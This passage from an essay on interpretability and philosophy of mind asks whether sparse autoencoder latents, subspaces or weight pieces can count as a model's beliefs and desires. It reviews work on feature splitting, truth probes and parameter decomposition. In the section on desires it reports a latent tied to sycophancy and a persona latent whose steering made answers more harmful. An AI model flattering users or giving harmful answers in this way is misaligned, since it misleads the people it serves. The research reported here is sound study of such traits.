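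In one test, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the average vector for a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the researchers changed only the six dimensions. Removing those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where a line break came next.

However, one of their results counts against the simplest version of the tiling hypothesis. If dictionaries divide a curve arbitrarily, a larger dictionary should divide it into shorter ranges, but three dictionaries of different sizes had latents with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues call this division canonical "in some sense", and suggest that the start of the line gives it a fixed starting point. They did find some splitting of another kind. Three latents covered roughly the same range of counts, but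 one was active whatever the line width, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line. These latents combine the count with another property, much as a latent for blue squares combines a color with a shape.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes similar latents in open models. Each latent's activity peaks near a particular position in the line, and the paper notes that automatic labels often miss the latents' role in counting.

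In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperatures, ages and colors. A dictionary could capture a curve with only as many latents as the curve's subspace has dimensions, but the five autoencoder designs they trained needed many more on average. Bhalla and colleagues think this helps explain why two training runs produce different latents, since many different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well.

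### Why single directions multiply

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how quickly the number of latents must grow. Suppose a feature has d dimensions, its vectors have length t, and the dictionary can use k latents at once to rebuild it. If k is less than d, keeping the error below ε requires at least this many latents:

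N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

C is a constant that depends on d and k but not on the error. With one active latent, the exponent is d − 1. For a circle, which has two dimensions, ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many latents, as in the step from 32 to 315. For a feature that fills six dimensions, the same gain in accuracy raises the minimum number of latents by a factor of 100,000. If the dictionary can use d latents at once, d latents are enough.

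A dictionary that can have several latents active at once could therefore avoid the explosion by using one latent for each axis. The second part of the proof shows that the usual penalty on total activity discourages this solution, because adding a latent that points between the axes lowers the best achievable loss. Dalili and Mahdavi conclude that training pushes dictionaries toward covering each feature with one active latent at a time.

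That conclusion is probably too strong for real autoencoders. The proof assumes vectors of a fixed length and the best possible activities, which a simple encoder may not find. When Michaud and colleagues trained ordinary encoders on vectors of varying length, tiling stopped early. TopK autoencoders also have no penalty on total activity.

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is to give each latent a group of directions instead of one. Their autoencoder measures how strongly each group responds, keeps the strongest few groups, and sets the rest to zero. An active group counts once toward this limit however many of its directions it uses, though a separate penalty discourages a group from having more dimensions than it needs. They prove that, for a single feature considered alone, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group if the group is large enough.

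On GPT-2 small, this design had an average absorption rate of 0.046, while the best of five standard designs trained on the same data had 0.114. Descriptions of its latents were about as accurate. On Mistral 7B the improvement was smaller, from 24.0 to 18.3 percent, though the new autoencoder had only half as much training data. Since the language models did not change, these results suggest that some absorption comes from limiting each latent to one direction.

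### Subspaces that recur when their latents do not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* whether latents that do not recur across training runs still have something in common. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on the same layer of GPT-2 small, changing only the starting weights. About 52 percent of the latents recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent of them.

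The second group, the unstable latents, pointed in different directions in each run but spanned much the same subspace. The main directions of the unstable latents in one run described the unstable latents in another almost as well as the other run's own main directions did.

An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen. The data contained 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained on these data recovered the other 80 features almost every time. But a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another training run only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

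But the subspace of unstable latents in GPT-2 small is far larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues measured it as spreading over roughly 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions. Its latents respond to many unrelated things, including punctuation and fragments of words, so it is much too broad to be a single concept, let alone a single belief. Turning off unstable latents also affected the model's predictions much less than turning off stable ones, even when the researchers turned off four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. They caution that their experiments don't show that every unstable latent arises in the same way as those in the artificial data.

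### Would the belief be the subspace or a position in it?

Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku has written 50 characters of a line. The best candidate for its belief that there are 50 characters is the vector's position on the curve, which changes with the count and affects what the model does next. The latents for 35 to 55 and for 45 to 65 are both active, but each is also active at many other counts, so neither is a good candidate. The six-dimensional subspace isn't a good candidate either, because it is the same at every count.

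Treating the curve as the unit fits Lewis's refinement that belief is strictly a relation between believers and propositions, since the curve similarly relates the model to counts. The curve also gives us one description of all ten latents, like the one that covered Lewis's two calculators, so we don't have to treat the latents as rival candidates.

The position on the curve also plays part of a belief's role. It combines with the line width and the length of the next word to cause a line break, much as B combines with other states in the clauses about Paris. It can also be wrong. In records of changes to code, "@@" can mark a new place to start counting characters. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary text, the parts of the model that count characters attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break reliably. But Gurnee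 and colleagues compare the counting to perception, and a running count of characters may not be a belief at all.

If the candidates for a belief are positions on the curve, some differences between dictionaries no longer matter. Two dictionaries that divide the curve in different places have different latents but can still give the vector the same position. The choice of axes doesn't matter either. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem leaves the axes within a group free to rotate, so two researchers might give Wednesday different coordinates but agree that it lies between Tuesday and Thursday.

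### Where does one subspace end and another begin?

The boundaries between subspaces are harder to settle. Engels and colleagues found separate groups of latents for days, months and years, 35 latents in total. In the autoencoder that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on the same model, a single group of six directions responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. So the unit might be a circle for days or a larger subspace for time, depending partly on how many directions the researcher allows per group. Accounting for 90 percent of the variation in the raw activations for these concepts takes 14 dimensions, so six may not capture everything the model represents about them.

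Most of the dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained had some latents for the last digit of a year, active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. A model could represent 1987 as a point on a curve or as a combination of a decade and a last digit.

The method used to group latents also matters. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions. When Bhalla and colleagues tried this on colors, days and temperatures, it failed to separate the three concepts, while two measures based on which latents are active together worked much better. Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature could in principle settle where one unit ends, but in practice it gives only a degree of irreducibility. That degree depends on how the feature's values are distributed in text, not on how the model uses them.

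An intervention could provide better evidence. If researchers could change the model's representation of the day without affecting how it uses the month, the two would be separate causes even if they shared a subspace. The story about Clouseau requires this kind of separation, but the experiments on days and months tested each circle in its own task, so they did not test for it.

### Quantities, cycles and Paris

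Nearly all the evidence for curves comes from quantities and cycles, such as temperatures, character counts and days of the week. Their values are ordered, so a position between two of them has a clear meaning, but there is no obvious midpoint between "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of Italy".

Of these experiments, those by Bhalla and colleagues come closest to studying beliefs or other attitudes. They found groups of latents for political bias and for uncertainty in scientific writing. The second group tracks how much measurement error or imprecision a text describes, not how unsure the model is. They identified it from which latents are active together, so it has less support than the circles that Engels and colleagues manipulated.

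A subspace doesn't have to contain a curve, though. The three Paris latents for quiz questions, travel plans and government news might lie in one subspace, and a position in it might be a better candidate for B than any of the three. But Rome and Berlin might lie there too, in which case the subspace would represent capital cities in general. An autoencoder might find a subspace for Paris if its groups are small and one for capitals if they are larger. Even a position that identified Paris and France together might represent only the pair, without the model taking Paris to be the capital of France.

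## Is a dictionary feature the right kind of thing to be a belief or a desire?

A belief is true or false, but most of what autoencoders find is more like the meaning of a single word, which is neither. The search for B has so far assumed that a latent, or a position in a subspace, could be a belief. If latents are the wrong kind of thing, no dictionary size will reveal the model's belief about Paris.

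### From concepts to propositions

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which looks for the concepts a system uses, such as "cat" or "election", from propositional interpretability, which looks for its propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting the Golden Gate Bridge to be large. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know the proposition, we may not know the model's attitude to it. A model that represents an earthquake might believe that it has happened, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

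A latent for Paris is therefore not enough for a belief. A belief also needs something to combine Paris, France and the idea of a capital into a claim that is true or false, and something to mark that claim as believed rather than merely considered.

Chalmers thinks autoencoders are better suited to concepts than to propositions. He allows that a few latents may stand for propositions, such as the proposition that some code is unsafe, but says it is "out of the question" that every proposition has its own latent. A thousand cities and 200 countries give 200,000 propositions of the form "X is the capital of Y". A model can process any of them, including ones it has probably never read, such as "Lyon is the capital of Peru", so it must build most of them from parts.

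A large dictionary can hide this problem because its latents can represent more specific combinations of concepts without representing propositions. Training favors giving common combinations their own latent, as with blue squares. "Paris", "capital" and "France" often occur together, so a large dictionary may well contain a latent that people would label "Paris is the capital of France". But the same latent might also be active on "Paris is not the capital of France" or "Is the capital of France Paris or Lyon?", because those sentences contain the same concepts.

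Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that looks for binding directly, in a model that reads about several people and where they live. One probe finds the names, another finds the countries, and a third matches each name to its country, using a subspace in which bound items share their values. Together they produce a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method covers only the kinds of proposition that the researchers chose in advance, but it suggests that binding is something extra in the activations, which we would miss if we listed only the latents for Greg and Italy.

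### What marks a proposition as believed?

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how models keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts. In one of its stories, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what color it is.

The researchers copied part of the model's activations from one story into another and found a subspace that controlled which color the model gave. A subspace trained to control answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 percent of its usual effect. So this subspace represents the color but doesn't determine whether it is the color Anna believes or the true one.

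Which color the model gave depended on another subspace, at the end of the question. When the researchers replaced its contents with those from a story about a different object in a different color, the model switched from the cup's real color to the color Anna believed it was, and never gave the color from the other story. When they removed this subspace from the model OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about Anna's belief fell from 96 percent to zero.

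The model attributes these beliefs to Anna, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of the states they found count as beliefs. A model's own beliefs may work differently. If they work the same way, no single latent could be B, because an autoencoder decomposes the activation vector for one token at a time, and B would consist of a content at one token and a mark at another.

### Four criteria for a belief

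Another approach is to ask first what a representation must do to count as a belief, and then look for one that does it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal tag that a model attaches to sentences it treats as true and uses in deciding what to write. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four criteria for such a tag, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

- **Accuracy:** the tag is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
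- **Coherence:** the tag is consistent. A sentence and its negation don't both count as true, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the tag works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the tag in the way that it would rely on a belief.

No single criterion is enough to identify a belief. Probes in one earlier experiment were more than 80 percent accurate on common facts, but the test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. Coherence alone is too weak because properties other than truth can be coherent, such as being something most Westerners believe.

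They illustrate use with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was relying on the representation. Use is hard to test in general because what a model does with a belief depends on its goal, and true beliefs are as helpful for deceiving someone as for informing them.

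Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, a study for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained linear probes on a model's main activation vectors and on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

| Criterion | What they found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth |
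| Use | Pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the model did |
| Coherence | Moderate, based on calibrated probes and on testing across datasets |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects |

The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism. The uniformity result is perhaps the least secure, since training a probe on varied data pushes it to find a direction that works for all of it. Researchers still disagree about whether models have one direction for truth or several for different kinds of statement.

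### Do the criteria favor a grain?

A truth tag is closer to Lewis's single relation of belief than to the belief about Paris. At most, it marks some content as believed, and something else has to supply that content. The choice between one broad Paris latent and three narrow ones is about the content.

If we read only the latent for quiz questions, the model would seem to lose its belief whenever it planned a trip, so that latent does poorly on the criterion of uniformity. We do much better if we count the belief as present when any of the three latents is active, but the single broad latent from a smaller dictionary could do just as well. The criteria rule out each narrow latent by itself, but they give us no reason to choose the group of three over the broad latent, or the reverse. They would count against a broad latent with gaps caused by absorption, but that is a reason to reject a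 particular dictionary, not to prefer large or small ones in general.

Uniformity also depends on our tools. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because it makes a representation useful to the people studying the model. If we learned where to look for each kind of belief, a representation that now seems scattered could become uniform, and they mention that sparse autoencoders might bring this about. The requirement is reasonable if the aim is to measure beliefs. It is less helpful to someone following Lewis, because a belief can play its role without being easy for an outsider to read.

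### Must the parts of a vector be parts of its meaning?

Latents also may not be the building blocks of meaning. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, uses the name "feature composition view" for the idea that a model builds the meaning of a word out of features. The meaning of "king" might consist of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". One argument for this view is that an autoencoder rebuilds the vector for a word by adding up latents, so the latents must be its parts.

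Grindrod replies with an analogy in which every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and different combinations of them would rebuild many different words. Words that share a column have something in common, but it comes from the font and page layout, not from meaning. Latents could likewise rebuild a vector without being parts of its meaning.

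Grindrod accepts that latents have one advantage over the columns, because people can often interpret them, so he looks at what they respond to. Four latents from an early dictionary were noticeably active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One was for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one for words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and one for verbs to do with the body. The latent for "grow" supplies almost all of the word's meaning, so the dictionary has hardly broken that meaning down. Grindrod expects larger dictionaries to do worse, because one with tens of millions of latents has more latents than the language has words, so nothing pushes it to find a small stock of basic meanings.

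Grindrod defends holism, the view that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. A language model places words with similar meanings close together, and two models with different numbers of dimensions can still represent a word's meaning in the same way if its nearest neighbors are the same in both. Latents with related meanings also lie close together, so Grindrod adds them to the same network of relations, alongside words rather than beneath them.

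If holism is right, a latent can be meaningful without being atomic, so feature splitting is less of a threat to meaning. But holism doesn't determine how many items are in the network. Grindrod notes that another direction lies between any two, which could make the number infinite. He answers that we shouldn't expect anything meaningful halfway between the latents for salt and for air conditioning. That is plausible for salt, but a position between Monday and Tuesday was meaningful in the model Mistral. His answer also doesn't settle whether the network should contain the broad Paris latent, the three narrow ones, or all four.

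Other philosophers are more willing to treat features as concepts. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model gains a kind of conceptual understanding when it forms a feature that connects the different ways in which the same thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge latent makes such a connection, since it is active on both descriptions and pictures of the bridge. Turning it up also makes the model talk about the bridge constantly. Grindrod agrees that this kind of steering suggests that a feature has a causal role, but points out that it requires setting the feature's activity unusually high and can reduce the model's output to nonsense.

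These positions are compatible because a latent can work like a concept of the bridge without being a part the model uses to build larger meanings. Even if the reply succeeds, it establishes only a concept of Paris, and a belief about Paris also needs binding and a mark.

### Looking for standing beliefs in the weights

Latents could at most be occurrent beliefs, meaning beliefs that are active at a given moment. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that activation patterns in general are too brief to be lasting beliefs, and the same applies to latents. Chalmers likewise places lasting beliefs in a network's weights.

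In an experiment that Grindrod describes, a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It activated latents for capitals, states and Texas, which together made "Austin" more likely. Producing that answer didn't seem to require a latent for the proposition that Austin is the capital of Texas. The standing belief, if there is one, may be whatever in the weights leads from the Texas and capital latents to "Austin".

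Editing the weights is one way to look for such a belief, but the edits can be too narrow. Chalmers notes that the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could both say where it is and name it as a tower in Rome, so the researchers probably changed something less than a belief.

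Parameter decomposition takes a more systematic approach by dividing up a model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if training writes a model's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The interpretability company Goodfire gives the example that a model's weights might encode that Paris is the capital of France, and we should be able to remove this knowledge without making the model worse on texts that don't need it. This fits the idea of a standing belief, which is a belief someone holds even when they aren't using it.

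Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model with 67 million parameters. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. They write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the direction v is in the input and adds that much of the direction u to the output. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any given text. The model should also keep working when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible.

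### Do the pieces split too?

That last requirement is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose a matrix returns every vector in a plane unchanged. Two pieces, one for each axis, are enough to reproduce it. For the input (1, 0), the first piece returns (1, 0) and the second returns (0, 0), so removing the second makes no difference.

Suppose a decomposition used three pieces, each copying one of the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example. For the input (1, 0), the matching piece alone gives the right output. If one of the others is also on, the output is (1.25, −0.43) or (1.25, 0.43), which is too long and points the wrong way. If all three are on, it is (1.5, 0). A remainder could correct this when everything is on, but training also includes combinations without the remainder. The extra pieces therefore fail the requirement, and training should remove them. A sparse autoencoder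 has no such requirement, because its loss doesn't depend on what would happen if inactive latents were switched on.

The results are consistent with this reasoning. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from about 19,000 to 156,000, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

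This is the best evidence so far that a method can determine its own number of units, but two decompositions can use the same number of pieces without using the same pieces. The model also performed fairly well when an adversary had 20 steps to search for a harmful combination of pieces to remove, but broke down when it had 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible combination, and they have no fully satisfying answer to how much it should withstand. When they kept only the pieces that seemed to matter for each text, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 percent of its original training.

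The choice of grain comes up again when the pieces are grouped, which is necessary because each piece belongs to one matrix but a belief might involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the groups that minimize a score. With k groups, each use of a group adds log₂k for naming it, plus α times the number of pieces in it. Suppose that naming a group always adds 10, and that one piece matters on 100 tokens and another on 80 of the same tokens. As separate groups, they add 180 × (10 + α) to the score. As one group, they add 100 × (10 + 2α). Combining them gives a lower score only if α is below 40. The researchers choose α, and they say they didn't tune it carefully. If these pieces together stored the fact about Paris, the choice of α would decide whether that fact was one unit or two.

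It is also unclear whether any of the pieces are beliefs. Those that Bushnaq and colleagues examine closely handle things like pronouns, closing brackets and emoticons. They changed one piece so that the model tended to complete emoticons with a surprised face, although they admit that they picked an easy case. The piece that stores the fact about Paris is still only an illustration.

The method may not carry over easily to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

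Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62 percent. It ties each piece of the weights to one latent in the activations, so that the piece is on exactly when the latent is active. They argue that this is needed because a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't show which one the model uses. But it also makes the number of pieces equal to the number of latents, which the researcher chooses. They also dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because that requirement had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces are easier to interpret, but nothing obvious stops them from splitting as latents do.

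### Could a latent be a desire?

Desires raise many of the same questions as beliefs. In Chalmers's rough statement of the role of desire, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. In a loose sense even a thermostat has a goal, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A desire's effects on behavior depend on what the system believes.

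The latents that look most like desires affect a model's conduct. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so the latent seems more like a character trait than a desire. The results don't show that the model has an explicit goal of being sycophantic, though it might. In 2025, OpenAI reported several latents for personas, including a toxic one and some related to sarcasm. Turning up the latent for the toxic persona made a model's answers more harmful.

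Steering shows that such latents affect behavior, but not whether they are desires or habits, since both affect behavior. Suppose that turning up a latent makes a model praise a user's bad poem. We could then tell the model that this user hates flattery and enjoys harsh criticism. The model should start to criticize the poem if the latent is a desire to please the user, and keep praising it if the latent is only a habit of praising people. In most conversations the desire and the habit would produce the same behavior, because most people like praise.

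A persona latent is even less like a single desire. A toxic character would have many desires, a tone of voice and perhaps some unusual beliefs, so its latent seems more like a setting that changes many attitudes at once. The right level of detail is uncertain here too, since the toxic and sarcastic latents might be separate traits or parts of one broader trait that a smaller dictionary would represent with a single latent.

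Not knowing which state is a desire also makes beliefs harder to identify. In the Paris example, the model writes "Paris" because of B together with D, its desire to answer truthfully. If researchers turn up a persona latent and the model says the capital is Lyon, it may have lost the belief, or it may still have it but no longer want to tell the truth.

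## Can causal role settle which level of detail is the belief?

A functionalist can respond to feature splitting by ignoring how researchers made the dictionary. A dictionary's training determines which latents it contains, but not how removing one affects the model. On this view, we should test the effects of every candidate from any dictionary, broad or narrow, and call the one with the right effects the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use calls for the same kind of test.

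Testing causal role eliminates some candidates. A latent whose removal changes nothing isn't the belief, however convincing its label. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a latent can be strongly associated with a task without having a similarly large effect on it. But a broad candidate and a narrow one can both pass this test. When a model answers a quiz question about France, a small dictionary's broad Paris latent and a larger dictionary's quiz latent may both be active, and removing either may change the answer. To choose between them, we also need a criterion for when to prefer a general cause to a specific one.

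### The pigeon and the scarlet target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo discussed this kind of choice in 1992, using a pigeon called Sophie. A trainer has taught Sophie to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo's answer is that she pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet. She would have pecked at a crimson target too, so "scarlet" is too specific. "Colored" is too general, because she would have ignored a blue one. A cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include what made a difference and leave out what didn't.

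The principle helps defend the idea that mental states are causes. When someone in pain winces, a particular pattern of brain activity seems to explain the wince by itself. But if other patterns that amount to pain would have produced the same wince, then the pain is the proportional cause and the exact pattern, like scarlet, is too specific. The same argument can defend broad latents. If the model would have written "Paris" whichever Paris latent was active, then the broad state is the proportional cause.

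On a strong reading of the proportionality principle, the scarlet color did not cause the peck, while on a weaker reading it did, but citing scarlet explains the peck less well. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, treats proportionality as how fully a causal claim represents what a specified effect depends on.

On Woodward's version, a cause is proportional only to a particular effect. Suppose the trainer also teaches Sophie to turn in a circle when she sees scarlet, and only then. Red is the proportional cause of her pecking, and scarlet is the proportional cause of her turning. A problem arises if we define a word as the one property of the target that causes both. Neither color is proportional to both effects, because red is too general for the turning and scarlet is too specific for the pecking. Lewis defines a belief by many effects at once, so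 there could likewise be no level of detail that is proportional to all of them.

### Removing Paris

Suppose researchers test the broad Paris latent and the three narrow ones (for quiz questions, travel plans and government news) on two prompts. One asks for the capital of France, and the other for a hotel in the French capital. The invented figures below are the chances that the model responds correctly.

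| Intervention | Quiz question: writes "Paris" | Hotel request: searches in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Remove the broad latent | 10% | 10% |
| Remove the quiz latent | 10% | 95% |
| Remove all three narrow latents | 10% | 10% |
| Swap the active narrow latent for another | 95% | 10% |

In the last row, researchers replace the quiz latent with the travel latent on the quiz question and do the reverse on the hotel request.

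On the quiz question, all three removals do equal damage, so they don't show whether the model relied on a broad state or a narrow one. The quiz latent can't be the whole belief, because the model still acts on the fact that Paris is the capital in the hotel request when that latent is removed. Removing the broad latent has the same effect as removing the group of three, and the two may be descriptions of one state, like the registers in Lewis's calculators.

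The swap is like showing Sophie a crimson target. On the quiz question, the travel latent works as well as the quiz latent, so the proportional cause is that some Paris latent or other is active. On the hotel request, the quiz latent doesn't work, so the proportional cause is the travel latent. Clauses 2 and 4 include both effects in the role of B, but the broad state is proportional to the effect on the quiz question and the narrow state to the effect on the hotel request.

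A functionalist could accept an imperfect fit. The broad state contributes to both effects, though it is too general for one of them, and Lewis allowed that a mental term can apply to a state that fits the term's causal role imperfectly.

The hotel result might also be misleading. According to clause 4, B and F, the desire to find the user a hotel, together cause the search. If the travel latent combines Paris with part of that desire, the swap removes some of F while leaving B in place. Researchers could check this by adding a general travel direction after the swap. If the model searched in Paris again, the broad state would fit both clauses. If it didn't, the travel latent would have an effect that its parts lack, which would be good evidence for the finer grain.

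Proportionality may also exclude less needless detail than the pigeon example suggests. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a commentary on Woodward's account, considers a dial that controls a lightbulb. Some of the dial's positions have the same effect, but setting its exact position still gives full control over the bulb, so a description of the exact position is as proportional as a simpler one. By the same reasoning, a description of which of the three Paris latents is active is as proportional to the quiz answer as a description of only whether any of them is.

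The commentary adds that Woodward says far less about cases that aren't deterministic. A language model's output is a set of probabilities, and two narrow latents will rarely change them by exactly the same amount. If a difference between 95 and 94 percent counts as part of the effect, the broad description omits part of the effect, so proportionality favors the finer one.

### Training dictionaries on effects

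Researchers can also take effects into account when training a dictionary. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of dictionary for GPT-2 small. The standard kind learns to rebuild activation vectors. They trained the second kind to keep the model's predictions the same when the rebuilt vector is put back into the model and the remaining layers are run. They trained the third kind to do this and also to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals. The table compares three dictionaries that preserved the predictions about equally well.

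| What the dictionary learns to preserve | Latents active per token | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 |

The standard dictionary also seemed to split features more finely. Its latents had closer neighbors, and it had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "posted by". In the same region, the third dictionary's latents responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. So some of the standard dictionary's fine distinctions probably matter little to the model's predictions.

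Effects don't always favor a coarser level of detail, though. One group of latents, most of which responded to the marker that separates texts, had 48 latents in the third dictionary and two in the standard one.

Another result from Braun and colleagues is awkward for functionalists. When they trained the second kind of dictionary twice from different random seeds, the latents were quite different. Apparently, many sets of internal states can produce the same predictions through different computations in the later layers. The third kind gave similar latents each time. If we defined a belief only by what the model finally writes, we would have many candidates for it. Lewis's definition handles this better because it also includes effects on other inner states, such as the belief about the Louvre in clause 3.

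However, researchers who train on effects still have to choose a dictionary size. For all three kinds, a larger initial dictionary ended up with more latents in use. The third kind also brings back some of the original problem, because it rewards accurate reconstruction in later layers whether or not the model uses what is reconstructed.

End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as standard training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports slightly better performance from training a standard dictionary first and then briefly training it on predictions and reconstruction together. This reduces the compute needed, but the researcher still chooses how many latents to start with.

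### Groups of latents in attribution graphs

Circuit tracing follows causes through a model as it processes one prompt. Researchers replace part of each layer with a transcoder and draw an attribution graph, in which the points are mostly active latents and the arrows are their effects on one another and on the output. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, each arrow measures a direct effect, one that doesn't pass through any other point in the graph. These values are exact because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed. Attention patterns determine which tokens pass information to which others, so the graph misses any effect a latent has by changing them. This gap could be serious if a belief depends on combining a content at one token with a mark at another.

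A graph can have thousands of points, so researchers group related latents by hand into supernodes. The capitals, states and Texas groups in the Dallas example were supernodes. Supernodes seem to be what a functionalist needs, since each counts several latents as a single cause. But if people group latents because they seem to represent the same concept, the group isn't independent evidence that they act as a single cause in the model.

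Automating the work doesn't solve this. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to form and label the groups, but calls its method naive because it ignores the flow of effects between latents. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) groups latents by comparing the activation vectors on which they are active. Both methods could group two latents with different effects, or separate two with the same effects.

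The graphs also contain error terms for what the latents don't reproduce. Shi and colleagues report that in one 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 39 percent of the weighted influence from input to output passed through an error term at some point. If part of a belief's causal role runs through those terms, no grouping of the latents can capture the whole role.

### One latent, many effects

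Comparing latents by their effects would be easier if each latent had the same effect in every prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether this holds in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". They removed one latent at a time, recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed, and checked whether removing the same latent in other prompts changed the scores in the same direction.

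They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each, and began by selecting latents that seemed to help the model connect cities with countries.

| Dictionary design | Latents selected | Active in enough prompts to test | One consistent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 7,715 | 5 |
| TopK | 2,828 | 1,167 | 14 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 1,750 | 6 |

Another 14 to 36 percent of the latents Hoang and colleagues could test had effects that varied in only a few ways. For most of the rest, they found no simple pattern. They suggest this may be because removing a latent for France might make "Japan" more likely in one prompt and "Spanish" more likely in another.

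This is consistent with treating a latent as a belief, because a belief should have different effects in different circumstances, as B does. But it means that researchers can learn little about a latent's role by removing it on a single prompt. To decide whether two latents have the same role, they would have to compare the latents' effects across many situations.

A group of latents can also have a large effect when its members have no consistent effects individually. On a task where the model had to learn made-up labels for pairs of words, removing nine latents together cut accuracy from 100 percent to 18.4 percent, though none of them had one consistent effect by itself. Removing nine others with similar activity left accuracy at about 94 percent. A functionalist looking only at single latents could miss a cause that is obvious when the group is removed together.

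### Carrying a removal to another dictionary

If a latent corresponds to a state of the model, a second dictionary trained from a different random seed should contain something with the same effects. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images. Li removed a latent, separately removed its closest match in the second dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

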